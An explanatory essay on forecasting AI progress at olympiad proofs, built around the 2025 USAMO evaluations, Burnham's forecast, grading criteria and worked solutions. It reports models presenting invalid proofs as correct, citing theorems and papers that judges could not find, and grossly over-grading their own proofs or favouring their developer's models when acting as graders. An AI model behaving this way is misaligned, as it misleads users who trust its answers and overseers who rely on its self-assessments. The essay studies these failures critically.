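# Forecasting when reasoning models will solve olympiad proof problems from how close current models come

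## What is being forecast?

Mathematical olympiads are contests in which school students write complete proofs for a small number of difficult problems. In spring 2025, the best reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, failed most problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Some observers nonetheless saw much of what a solution needs in the failed attempts, and expected slightly better models to solve the easy and medium problems. The question is how well such near-misses predict what the next models will solve. The optimists were proved right about easy and medium problems in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It is still unclear how well near-misses on hard problems predict later success.

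AI mathematics has since moved past school contests. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, with varying levels of autonomy. Olympiads still suit the forecasting question better because they are held every year in the same format and graded by human experts.

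### The contests and their grading

The USAMO helps select the American team for the IMO, and the two contests share a format. Contestants face six problems over two days, three a day, with 4.5 hours each day. Graders mark each solution from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42. Even when a problem asks for a number or a formula, contestants must prove their answer. A correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, according to a preview of the 2025 IMO by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

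A full solution is a proof that earns all 7 points, or would after trivial repairs. Graders give partial credit sparingly, for steps in an incomplete proof that belong to a known solution. Scores on the two medium problems of the 2024 IMO fell into two clumps, with about a third of contestants getting full marks. A score of 2 out of 7 therefore does not mean that a solver is two-sevenths of the way to a proof.

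Medals are a poor measure of a model's ability. Gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, so the cut-off depends on how the humans did that year. Four full solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and the other years required five. A model's medal can also change with no change in its ability, because some papers suit it better than others.

### Easy, medium and hard

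Each day's problems usually go from easy to hard, so Problems 1 and 4 are easy, 2 and 5 are medium, and 3 and 6 are hard. Most high school students could not solve even Problem 1, and professional mathematicians sometimes struggle with Problems 3 and 6.

A problem's position is only a rough guide to its difficulty, so people who follow AI results also use the *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) by Evan Chen, who coaches the American IMO team. It rates problems from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, though few go above 50. A 5 is the easiest problem that could respectably appear at an IMO. A 25 could conceivably trouble students on the strongest national teams. A 40 is too hard for the medium slot, and a 50, which Chen labels "brutal", is a problem that perhaps fewer than five contestants solve. His descriptions suggest treating problems up to 15 as easy, 20 to 35 as medium, and 40 upwards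 as hard, though a 15 sometimes appears as a medium problem and a 35 as a hard one.

Chen warns that the ratings are "ultimately my personal opinion" and ends by calling them nonsense. But human scores are an imperfect substitute. He rates two problems from the 2017 IMO at 40, although contestants averaged 2.304 points on one and 0.042 on the other. He thinks a generous marking scheme inflated the higher average, and that the lower one resulted from contestants spending all their time on the higher-scoring problem.

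Chen's difficulty ratings are also harder to apply to AI because they are meant for well-trained students. He assumes that these students have not met an obscure theorem that would make a problem trivial, but the theorem may well be in a language model's training data. He also rates problems as harder when they need long, error-prone casework, which tires people more than machines.

Whether a model has solved a hard problem can depend on whether difficulty is judged by slot or by rating. Chen's ratings for the six problems of the 2025 IMO were 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. The experimental models solved the first five, including Problem 3, which was in a hard slot but had a medium rating, so they solved a hard problem only if difficulty is judged by slot. Ratings are subjective, but they are the better basis here because they describe the problem itself. Epoch AI has used them alongside a 10-point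 scale from the training company Art of Problem Solving, but that scale applies only to contests as a whole.

### Why a reasoning model need not be good at proofs

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. Developers then add reinforcement learning to make it a reasoning model. The model writes a long attempt at a problem, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In mathematics the reward can be simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Greg Burnham, who also writes for Epoch AI, explains in *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, on his blog Lemmata, why this training may improve proofs less than final answers.

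The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that works through a few small cases, spots the pattern and skips the proof gets the same reward of 1 as one that gives a rigorous argument. Lemmata (2025) found a clear example in February 2025 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest whose answers are whole numbers. OpenAI's model o1 once gave the right answer to Problem 14 after completely wrong reasoning. The automatic scoring counted this as a success, but olympiad graders would have given it at most one point.

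Developers could reward proofs directly, but then someone has to check them. Proofs in ordinary language leave out details that the reader can supply, and a harmless omission can look like a fatal gap. If a second model does the checking, the first may learn to write arguments that merely look convincing. Because of this risk, DeepSeek left learned reward models out of the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1.

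Some skill carries over from short answers to proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, which came out around or soon after the 2025 USAMO, solved its two easy problems, though as far as Burnham knew, nobody had trained them on proofs in any particularly direct way. It is hard to tell from short-answer scores how much skill carries over. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay about a benchmark of very difficult problems, could not rule out that a jump to 60% on the benchmark would reflect only an improvement from eighth-grade to ninth-grade level at proofs.

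### Burnham's forecast

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported the first evaluation of model-written proofs on the 2025 USAMO, and no model did well. Burnham argued in March that the models were closer than their scores implied. As he restated his argument that August in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), models like o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, seemed to have "a lot of the necessary raw material" for many of the problems, and minor improvements could probably get them there. He included Problem 2 among these problems, which Chen rates at 30. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved Problem 2.

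Burnham restated the forecast five months later, when he knew the outcome, so the restatement may be tidier than what he thought in March. It includes no date, probability or number of problems, and "minor improvements" could mean anything from longer thinking time to a new way of training.

His other writing from those months was more cautious. In Lemmata's *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, he gave two models the twelve problems from the 2024 IMO and the 2025 USAMO. By his own grading, o3-mini on its high setting proved one and Gemini 2.5 Pro proved three. He wrote that he "wouldn't jump the gun" about future ability, because having the right ideas is by far the harder part. He could not get any model to take a fairly standard first step on Problem 2. In his preview of the 2025 IMO, he wrote that models seemed to get what little partial credit they earned beyond the two easy problems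 by chance.

Others used the same results to judge the models' ability at the time. Marcus, in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, called their performance "abysmal" and pointed out that an o3 proof of Problem 2, which a defender of the models had posted as a success, was invalid. That is compatible with Burnham's forecast, because models can be bad at proofs in March and good at them in July. The more useful dispute is over whether the failed proofs in March were evidence of how models would do in July.

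To settle the forecast, one has to say when the next generation of models begins. A model generation is the set of frontier models that developers release within a few months of each other, before the successors arrive, and the boundary between generations is a convention. Deep Think, for example, is a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could count as part of the same generation or as the improved successor that Burnham had in mind.

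### What would count as success

Whether the forecast came true, and when, depends on which models count, how many attempts they get, what help they are given, and how many problems they must solve.

The public could not use the models that earned gold-medal scores in July 2025. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes an experimental model working under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) attributes Google's result to an advanced version of its system. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* also describes the entrants as new models in development.

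Models that had already been released did worse on the same exam. MathArena, a project led from ETH Zurich that tests models on new competition problems soon after each contest, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Gemini solved the problem that Chen rates at 25 and got substantial partial credit on the two he rates at 15. No released model solved Problem 1, the easiest for humans.

The number of attempts matters because a model that usually fails can still succeed now and then. Suppose that it solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

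pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 10%, pass@4 is about 34% and pass@32 about 97%. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is a valid proof, whereas a contestant submits only one solution. Best-of-n is closer to contest conditions because the model produces n attempts and a judge, often the model itself, picks one to submit. The success rate is pass@n multiplied by the probability that the judge picks a valid proof when there is one. If that probability is 50%, the best-of-32 success rate is about 48%.

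In spring 2025, models differed a lot in how well they judged their own proofs. In Burnham's twelve-problem test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote nine inadequate proofs and still passed two of them after two rounds of self-checking. o3-mini wrote eleven and still passed five. The sample is tiny and Burnham was the only grader, but the gap suggests that extra attempts helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more than o3-mini.

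A scaffold is a program around a model that makes it draft, check and revise over several calls. MathArena used one for its IMO figures. For each of four entries per problem, the model wrote 32 drafts and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, for a total of 128 drafts per problem. MathArena had the impression that this helped significantly. A UCLA professor claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved a full gold-medal performance with a scaffold and no additional training, though Burnham noted that nobody had independently verified this. If the claim holds, the model already had the underlying ability, and the improvement came entirely from the scaffold.

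Finally, one solved problem is weak evidence about its whole difficulty class. Deep Think's success on the USAMO showed that one style of medium problem was within reach. Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, which Chen rates at 35, calls for more creativity, and o4-mini on its high setting failed it in all 100 of Burnham's attempts. That puts its success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The public version of Deep Think failed the same problem six times out of six, which is much weaker evidence and is consistent with a success rate of almost 40%. A single olympiad is also too small a test, because it usually has only two medium problems. A model that solves 60% of such problems will get both about one time in three.

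Different combinations of these choices give different criteria, and by August 2025 they already gave different answers.

| Criterion | Models | Attempts and help | What they must solve | By August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | any, including experimental | unlimited, scaffold allowed | one medium problem | met, by Google's account |
| Contest | any, including experimental | one submission per problem, contest time | all easy and medium problems of one olympiad | met at the 2025 IMO |
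| Assisted | released | best-of-n or scaffold | all easy and medium problems of one olympiad | claimed, not verified |
| Unassisted | released | one attempt, no scaffold | all easy and medium problems of one olympiad | not met |
| Class | released | single attempts, no scaffold | medium problems from at least three olympiads, in 80% of attempts | not met |
| Hard | any, including experimental | one submission per problem | one problem with a MOHS rating of 40 or more | not met |

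The 80% threshold and the use of three olympiads are conventions, and stricter ones would be defensible. Every row requires solutions that a competent grader would judge complete and correct. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, solved a problem rated 40 from the 2024 IMO, but it writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check and is not a reasoning model in the sense used here.

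The problems should also be new to the model, since success tells us little if a solution was in its training data (contamination). The existence result is a little weak in this respect because Google announced it two months after the contest, when the problem was already public. Burnham wrote in March about available models and minor improvements, which fits the assisted and unassisted rows best. But the results that made his forecast look good by that summer belong to the existence and contest rows.

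## How did reasoning models score on olympiad proofs in spring 2025?

In the first test on the 2025 USAMO, six leading reasoning models each scored below 5%. Four stronger models released over the next ten weeks scored between 19% and 30% and earned nearly all their points on the two easy problems. No model in the test solved a medium or hard problem.

### The test

The contest took place on 19 and 20 March 2025. Within hours of the problems' release, researchers from ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University, began testing models on them. Each model attempted every problem four times. *Proof or Bluff?* reports that the researchers used a prompt to tell the models that human judges would grade their work, ask for every step of the proof, and warn that skipping important steps would lower the grade. The OpenAI models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

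Four judges marked the proofs. Each had been on a national IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so the judges checked solutions posted on a competition mathematics forum and based their own schemes on them. Two judges marked each proof independently. They saw only the final write-up, so good ideas that appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its write-up earned no marks.

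The marking scheme for Problem 1 shows what earned a point. The task was to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d once the odd number n is large enough. A solver got 1 point for writing a formula for each digit, 3 for rearranging it into a form that is easy to bound, 2 for bounding it, and 1 for choosing a large enough threshold for n and finishing the argument.

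The researchers later extended the test to eleven models. These are the average scores over four attempts, with the problems grouped by difficulty:

| Model | % | Total (of 42) | P1 (easy) | P4 (easy) | P2 (medium) | P5 (medium) | P3 (hard) | P6 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) | 30.0 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
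| o3 | 21.7 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| o4-mini | 19.0 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 3 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
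| o1-pro | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Of the models the paper counts as available before the problems became public, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and all the others scored under 5%. Gemini is a borderline case because its version label is dated 25 March, five days after the contest. The other three high scorers clearly came out after the problems were public, so they may have been trained on them.

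Grading was also not fully anonymous for the models added later, which include all four high scorers. Knowing which model wrote a proof may have swayed some marks, but it is unlikely to explain the jump from 0.5 to 7 on Problem 1 between the two versions of R1. Grok 3 was also added later and still scored under 5%.

### Two easy problems, solved some of the time

The seven weaker models produced 168 solutions between them, and only one, by Grok 3 on Problem 1, earned all 7 points. Spending more did not raise scores. Running o1-pro on the whole test cost $228, and it averaged 1.2 points, while the May version of R1 cost 91 cents and scored highest.

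The four stronger models earned about 96% of their points on Problems 1 and 4, but their reliability on those problems varied a lot. R1's May version solved Problem 1 in all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.5 on Problem 4, equivalent to two full solutions and two scores of zero. o4-mini nearly always did well on Problem 1, but it averaged 1.8 on Problem 4, so it fully solved that problem at most once in four attempts. Based on its averages, o3 fully solved each problem at most twice.

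Burnham noted in his July preview of the IMO for Epoch AI that no model solved Problem 4 every time. He expected that to change soon because reliability often improves with scale.

Problem 4 was the only geometry problem. The judges counted nine correct solutions among the models' 44 attempts. All nine relied on long algebraic computation and used no geometric insight, an approach few contestants would choose. The researchers doubted that this approach would work on harder problems.

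### How the proofs failed

The judges classified the first error in each failed proof as faulty logic, an unjustified assumption, a lack of creativity, or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common.

Claude 3.7 made an error of this kind on Problem 2, which asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Claude tried to show that, if all the roots were real, the polynomial would have a divisor with no zero coefficients, contradicting the problem's conditions. It compared two possible divisors that differed in a single root, and showed that if both had a zero coefficient in the same position, a related quantity would also be zero. It had made this argument for only one position, but it then asserted that, by "continuing this logic", every such quantity would be zero, which is impossible.

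One of o3-mini's attempts at Problem 4 failed because it tacitly assumed, without justification, that a point C lies outside a circle. The solver must prove that C is the midpoint of X and Y, the two points where the circle crosses a line. The midpoint of a chord is always inside the circle, so the assumption contradicted the statement to be proved.

The judges recorded a lack of creativity when an attempt's whole strategy was wrong. Problem 3 describes a game in which Alice sets a rule for connecting cities by roads and Bob then places infinitely many cities. Alice wins if the roads connect all the cities without crossing. She has a winning strategy, but o3-mini and most of the other models argued from the start that Bob wins, so fixing the details of their proofs would not have made them correct. Models also tended to try the same wrong strategy in all four attempts, which limits the benefit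 of extra attempts. Flash Thinking was an exception. On Problem 6, which is about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle, it moved between several methods and finished none of them.

o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial", even when the whole proof depended on them. Burnham had noticed a similar habit in February, when he went through its answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) on Lemmata. In incorrect solutions, o3-mini tended to call its dubious steps "miraculous". On the last problem, for example, it claimed that even a "miraculous cancellation" could add only one factor of 3 to a sum, and so ruled out solutions that do exist.

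Other failures look like habits from training on final answers. Developers usually tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find and check it. On Problem 5, which asks for all the values of k that make an expression a whole number, QwQ correctly concluded that the answer is every even number, but then reasoned that the problem required a boxed answer and boxed 2. Flash Thinking ended Problem 6, which asks only for a proof, with "The final answer is Yes". On Problem 2, it checked one polynomial, with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and declared the result true for all polynomials, a kind of guess that rewards for final answers do not penalise.

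Calculation errors rarely caused failures, except in the original R1. On Problem 5, it computed a sum of fourth powers as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016, so it rejected a correct value of k. The May version of R1 made no critical calculation errors.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it cited theorems and papers that the judges could not find. It did this in all four attempts at Problem 6.

### The gap between short answers and proofs

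These scores were surprising because the same models did so well on the AIME, a short-answer contest that American students take to qualify for the USAMO. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly above the 84.4% listed for the top 1% of human participants. The model scored about 25% on the USAMO.

o3-mini makes for a cleaner comparison, because it came out in January 2025, before that year's AIME, while Gemini came out afterwards and may have seen the problems. In his review of the first of the two 2025 AIME papers, Burnham put Problems 1 to 12 among those that the best models could solve. o3-mini got Problem 13 some of the time, and never got the last two. So a model that could handle most of a fifteen-problem qualifying paper scored 2% on the contest that the paper leads to.

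The requirement to write proofs explains only part of the gap between the models' AIME and USAMO scores, because the USAMO is also much harder. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* places AIME problems between 2 and 6 on a rough 10-point difficulty scale, while the hardest problem on the 2025 USAMO is rated 9. The models would probably have done worse on the USAMO than on the AIME even if it had asked only for answers.

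Problem 5 helps to separate the two effects because it requires a short answer as well as a proof. QwQ found the right set of numbers in at least one attempt but still averaged 0.0 on the problem. In an answer-only contest, it would have received full marks for that attempt if it had boxed the right answer. But R1 made an arithmetic slip on the same problem that would have lost it the marks in either format.

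### Two readings of the same failures

*Proof or Bluff?* concludes that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". It suggests that existing training methods may not be enough for tasks that need such precise logic, and says that substantial advances will be necessary. This assessment is partly a forecast and conflicts with Burnham's view that minor improvements would probably suffice for many of the problems.

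Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more concerned that the models presented wrong proofs with confidence than with how many problems they could solve. They did not think it shameful to fail at the USAMO, since many professional mathematicians find the problems hard, but human contestants usually know when they have not solved a problem. People who ask a model for help may trust a plausible answer without checking it. Marcus and Davis thought the important challenge was to get models to say "I give up", and had seen no evidence that any prompt helped with that.

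Some of the models' defenders replied that better prompts would have produced better proofs. Marcus and Davis accepted that prompts can matter, but thought anyone making this claim should provide evidence. They added that students do not need to be told to think hard. The researchers had already tried the easiest improvement by asking in their prompt for complete proofs with no important steps missing.

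The researchers also tried to automate the grading, and the results support the worry about self-checking. They gave three models the marking schemes and a correct solution to each problem, and asked them to grade the proofs. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges gave them 0.9. Claude 3.7 also gave marks that were far too high. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human ones, but it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models.

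When Marcus and Davis wrote, every model in the test had consistently presented its solutions as correct. Within weeks, the researchers added o3, and two of its four attempts at Problem 2 included an admission that it could not give a rigorous solution. This shows that a reasoning model could sometimes detect its own failure, but two attempts by one model are too few to show that false claims of success were disappearing.

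Burnham thought some of the failures probably didn't reflect a deep limitation. In Lemmata's *rate my rate my proof*, he describes an o3-mini proof that claimed to cover n = 2 but whose argument was valid only for n ≥ 3. When he asked about n = 2 alone, o3-mini found the correct argument. He guessed that more thinking time would fix the mistake.

He attributed the stray points on medium and hard problems to chance and did not base his optimism on them. The scores support that explanation. Claude 3.7 earned more on those four problems than any other model, with an average of 1.1 points out of 28, but did not fully solve even an easy problem. o4-mini did well on Problem 1 but earned nothing on the four. If stray points were a sign of being close to a solution, one would expect the stronger models to earn more of them. A point can also take little work, since writing down the formula for a digit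 was enough to earn one on Problem 1.

### What the averages can settle

The average scores show that nobody could rely on a reasoning model for an olympiad proof in March 2025, and neither Burnham nor his opponents disputed that. The averages also separate the four stronger models from most of the others, but the researchers' statistical test could not rank the models within either group because four attempts per problem are too few for finer comparisons.

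Average scores are much less useful for deciding whether the models were close. An average of 3.5 out of 7 could come from a model that solves a problem half the time, or from one that always gets halfway and stops. More attempts and a good way to choose between them would be enough for the first model, but not for the second, which is missing a step. Averages near zero are even less informative. One participant on the Lean community's forum (2025), whose members write proofs that a computer can check, argued that USAMO problems are so hard that scores on them provide little information. Many capable mathematicians with no olympiad training would also score very poorly on them.

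Faulty logic was the most common error the judges recorded, but they classified only the first error in each proof, so an attempt that failed on logic may also have had a hopeless strategy. The result therefore doesn't clearly favour Burnham, even if a gap in the logic is easier to repair than a hopeless strategy.

The average scores also can't settle Marcus and Davis's complaint. The two cared most about the difference between a confident bluff and an honest admission of failure, but both score 0.

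A score near zero is weak evidence about how soon a model will solve a problem. No model in the test averaged more than 0.5 on Problem 2, and o3-mini, which Burnham thought had much of the raw material, averaged 0.1. Yet Google announced in May that Deep Think had solved it. Scores on the hard problems were just as low, but when Epoch AI reviewed the results after that summer's IMO, it found that no model had solved the hardest of them even once.

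## Which steps could those models take, and which did they miss?

The reasoning models of spring 2025 could recall obscure facts, carry out long calculations and often fill in the details of a step once someone suggested it. They were much worse at finding such steps themselves. The best example is Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, where the usual human solution starts with a short, standard simplification that Burnham never got a model to produce.

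### A proof of Problem 2

The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Contestants had to prove that P has a nonreal root if, for some positive whole number k smaller than n, every degree-k polynomial with real coefficients that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero.

The case k = 2 shows the idea. Suppose P has at least three roots, all of them real, and pick any three, p, q and r. The polynomial (x − p)(x − q) = x² − (p + q)x + pq divides P, so one of its coefficients is 0. The leading coefficient is 1, and pq is nonzero because P has a nonzero constant term and so 0 is not a root. Hence p + q = 0. In the same way p + r = 0, so q = r, which is impossible because P has no repeated roots. The argument uses only three roots, so it works however many others P has.

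The full proof extends this to any k.

1. Suppose, for contradiction, that all n roots of P are real. Choose any k + 1 of them and let R be the polynomial with leading coefficient 1 and exactly those roots. Every degree-k divisor of R also divides P, so it has a zero coefficient. R therefore meets all the conditions that P does, and it is enough to find a contradiction for R. This is the reduction to n = k + 1.

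2. Write R as (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…, with k + 1 factors. The numbers r₁, r₂, … are real, nonzero and all different. Removing one factor at a time gives k + 1 quotients of degree k, and each of them has a zero coefficient.

3. A quotient has k + 1 coefficients. The first is 1 and the last is a product of nonzero numbers, so the zero must be in one of the k − 1 places between them. There are more quotients than places, so by the pigeonhole principle two quotients have a zero in the same place. Call that place x^m, and suppose that these two quotients are the ones without x + r₁ and x + r₂. (If k = 1, there are no places in between and the contradiction is immediate.)

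4. Let Q be R with both of those factors removed, and let u and v be the coefficients of x^m and x^(m−1) in Q. The quotient without x + r₁ is (x + r₂)Q, and its coefficient at x^m is r₂u + v. For the other quotient it is r₁u + v. Both are 0, so subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)u = 0. Since r₁ and r₂ are different, u = 0, and then v = 0. Q has two adjacent zero coefficients.

5. All the roots of Q are real and different. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a polynomial has a root between any two neighbouring real roots of the polynomial, so the derivative of Q also has only real, distinct roots, and so does each further derivative until only a constant is left. Differentiate Q m − 1 times. The lower terms disappear, and the terms in x^(m−1) and x^m were missing already, so every term that survives contains x² or a higher power. At least one survives, because the leading coefficient of Q is 1.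 The result has a double root at 0, which is a contradiction.

*USAMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) takes the same route, and the two proofs differ in only one detail. Chen concludes that u and v are 0 because the r's are nonzero, but this step requires r₁ and r₂ to be different. If both were 1, then u = 1 and v = −1 would satisfy both equations. The problem rules out repeated roots, so changing one word fixes the slip, and a grader would probably let it pass.

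Chen gives a second proof of the last step, using Descartes' rule of signs. The rule limits the number of positive roots to the number of sign changes between successive nonzero coefficients, so applying it to both Q(x) and Q(−x) limits the number of nonzero real roots. One missing term between two nonzero coefficients need not lower this limit, but two or more missing in a row leave the polynomial with fewer real roots than its degree. For example, x³ − 1 has no x² or x term, and only one of its three roots is real.

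### The missing reduction

Chen states the reduction in a single sentence. Burnham called it a very standard observation that people make all the time in algebra and analysis classes, and he thought the harder parts of the problem came later. In an illustrative marking outline, he gave 1 point for the reduction and 2 for the two adjacent zeros.

But Burnham reported on Lemmata that none of the models MathArena had tested made the reduction. He sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high (o4-mini on its high reasoning setting) dozens more times, and neither made it.

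Perhaps the models considered the step and dropped it because they couldn't see what it was for. To check, Burnham wrote a prompt that asked them not to solve the problem but to list as many observations, lemmas and reductions as possible, even if most were useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini-high all produced plenty of ideas, but never this step. They ran out of concrete observations fairly quickly and switched to approaches that relied on background knowledge.

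Burnham then told o4-mini-high the step and asked whether it made sense. The model explained correctly, if wordily, why it did. He had also noticed that models could often work out the details when he gave them broad hints.

The hint test shows that o4-mini-high could justify the reduction, but that is far from solving the problem, since the test didn't require the model to go on to the pigeonhole argument and the adjacent zeros. Burnham also asked only about a valid step. A model that tends to agree with its user would have said yes to an invalid one too, although that tendency alone wouldn't produce a correct explanation.

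Burnham got a stronger result on Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO, which asks for the pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The trick is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1. In about a dozen attempts without help, neither o4-mini-high nor Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it. Burnham then gave them the trick and named the theorem to use with it. With that help, o4-mini-high wrote a valid proof, which suggests it had been missing only one idea. Gemini didn't seem to use the hint.

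### Was the step as easy as it looks?

Burnham thought he might be underestimating how hard the reduction on the USAMO problem is. Perhaps a solver has to work much further into the problem before thinking of the step, in which case finding it is nearly as hard as solving the whole problem.

The structure of the proof gives this some support. Suppose that P has ten roots and k is 5. Each choice of five roots gives a divisor of degree 5, so there are 252 of them, and each has a zero coefficient in one of four places. The pigeonhole principle already shows that many divisors share a place. But comparing two divisors that share a place gives nothing useful if they have no roots in common. The comparison works when they differ in a single root, and using only six of the roots guarantees this for every pair. So a solver who hasn't yet thought of comparing divisors has little reason to make this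 reduction, even though it comes first in the finished proof.

A person might still find the step just by trying small cases. Anyone who solves the problem for three roots and k = 2 will probably notice that extra roots make no difference. Burnham expected a solver to find the step after playing around with the problem for a while, and the observations prompt gave the models a chance to explore it in this way.

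He also said that a better prompt or more samples might have produced the reduction, and he asked readers to show him if they could get it. One reader replied that adding worked examples to the prompt had helped with other kinds of proof. A model that succeeds a few per cent of the time can also fail dozens of times in a row. His remaining explanation was that developers hadn't trained the models directly on proofs.

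A step is a bottleneck if a model almost never finds it and every solution within the model's reach requires it. Explicitly reducing to n = k + 1 was not a bottleneck for these models, because a solution doesn't need it as a separate step. The solution on the AoPS Wiki's *2025 USAMO Problems/Problem 2* page opens by assuming that all the roots are real and taking any k of them, without reducing first. A solver can start like this and pick out k + 1 roots only when the comparison needs them. Claude 3.7's failed attempt had something like the comparison in step 4, but it made a false claim about every position when it needed only one position and the argument from Rolle's theorem. The idea behind the reduction may still well have been a bottleneck for these models.

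Deep Think's solution in May shows that whatever held the models back on this problem did not hold for long.

### Recalling facts and carrying out a plan

Models did best where they could use what they had learned in training. Problem 3 of the USAMO, the game between Alice and Bob, is related to Gabriel graphs, which join two points if no other point lies in the disk whose diameter is the segment between them. Epoch AI noted in its preview of the 2025 IMO that models recognised this connection, and Burnham thought it likely that the organisers hadn't expected any contestant to.

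Alice wins by choosing a rule that makes the roads form a Gabriel graph, but a solver who recognises this must still prove that the roads connect all the cities and never cross. Chen proves the second part in a few lines. If two roads crossed, their four endpoints would form a quadrilateral with an angle of at least 90 degrees. The city at that corner would lie in the disk whose diameter is the road between its two neighbours, so that road couldn't exist. Most of the models in the MathArena test instead gave arguments that Bob wins.

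Models sometimes solve a hard problem mainly by recalling a fact. On Problem A6 of the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled a formula for the determinant of a Hankel matrix, a square array of numbers with equal entries along each rising diagonal. Burnham reports on Lemmata that this formula let the model solve the problem, which was the last of its set and normally would be one of the two hardest in the contest. He considered the use of the formula fair because the solution guide he used also drew on earlier published work. But the problem was hard for people largely because they didn't know the formula.

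The models also did well at long calculations. One problem from the 2025 AIME was to find a point where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets its image after a 60-degree rotation around the origin. According to Epoch AI's evaluation of Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025, all the frontier models reliably got the answer by writing out the equation of the rotated curve, combining it with the original and solving the resulting fourth-degree equation. A clever contestant can instead notice that the rotation has the same effect here as reflection in a certain line, so they only need to find where the parabola meets that line.

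The reflection is also a reduction, but the models did not need it because the calculation was manageable. Skipping such a step does not hurt them on a short-answer problem. On the USAMO polynomial problem, there is no obvious calculation to use instead, because n and k can be any size.

Burnham saw a later example on Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, which involves covering a triangular arrangement of points with n lines. When n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, and repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3. Epoch AI reported that Chen justifies the reduction in one sentence, while the experimental models from Google and OpenAI needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham attributed this to a lack of spatial intuition, but that can't explain the failure on the polynomial. The models still found and proved the reduction,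 so by July the best of them could sometimes make up for a missing insight with more work.

### Turbo the snail

A well-chosen hint helps much less on Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO. Turbo the snail must get from the top row to the bottom row of a grid with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. There is one hidden monster in every row except the first and last, and no column contains more than one. Turbo moves between neighbouring cells. When he meets a monster, he goes back to the top and starts a new attempt, remembering what he has learned. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he reaches the bottom.

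The answer is 3, which surprises most people given the size of the grid. On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. The rest of that column is safe, so if the monster isn't at the edge, he only needs to get into the column below it. He can go around on the left or the right, and each route crosses one cell of the third row that might contain a monster. The third row has only one monster, so at least one route is safe, and he has two attempts left to try them. If the first monster is at the edge, he needs a different, staircase-shaped route. Two attempts can't guarantee success, because the first cell he enters in the second row may contain a monster, and on the next attempt so may the first cell he enters in the third.

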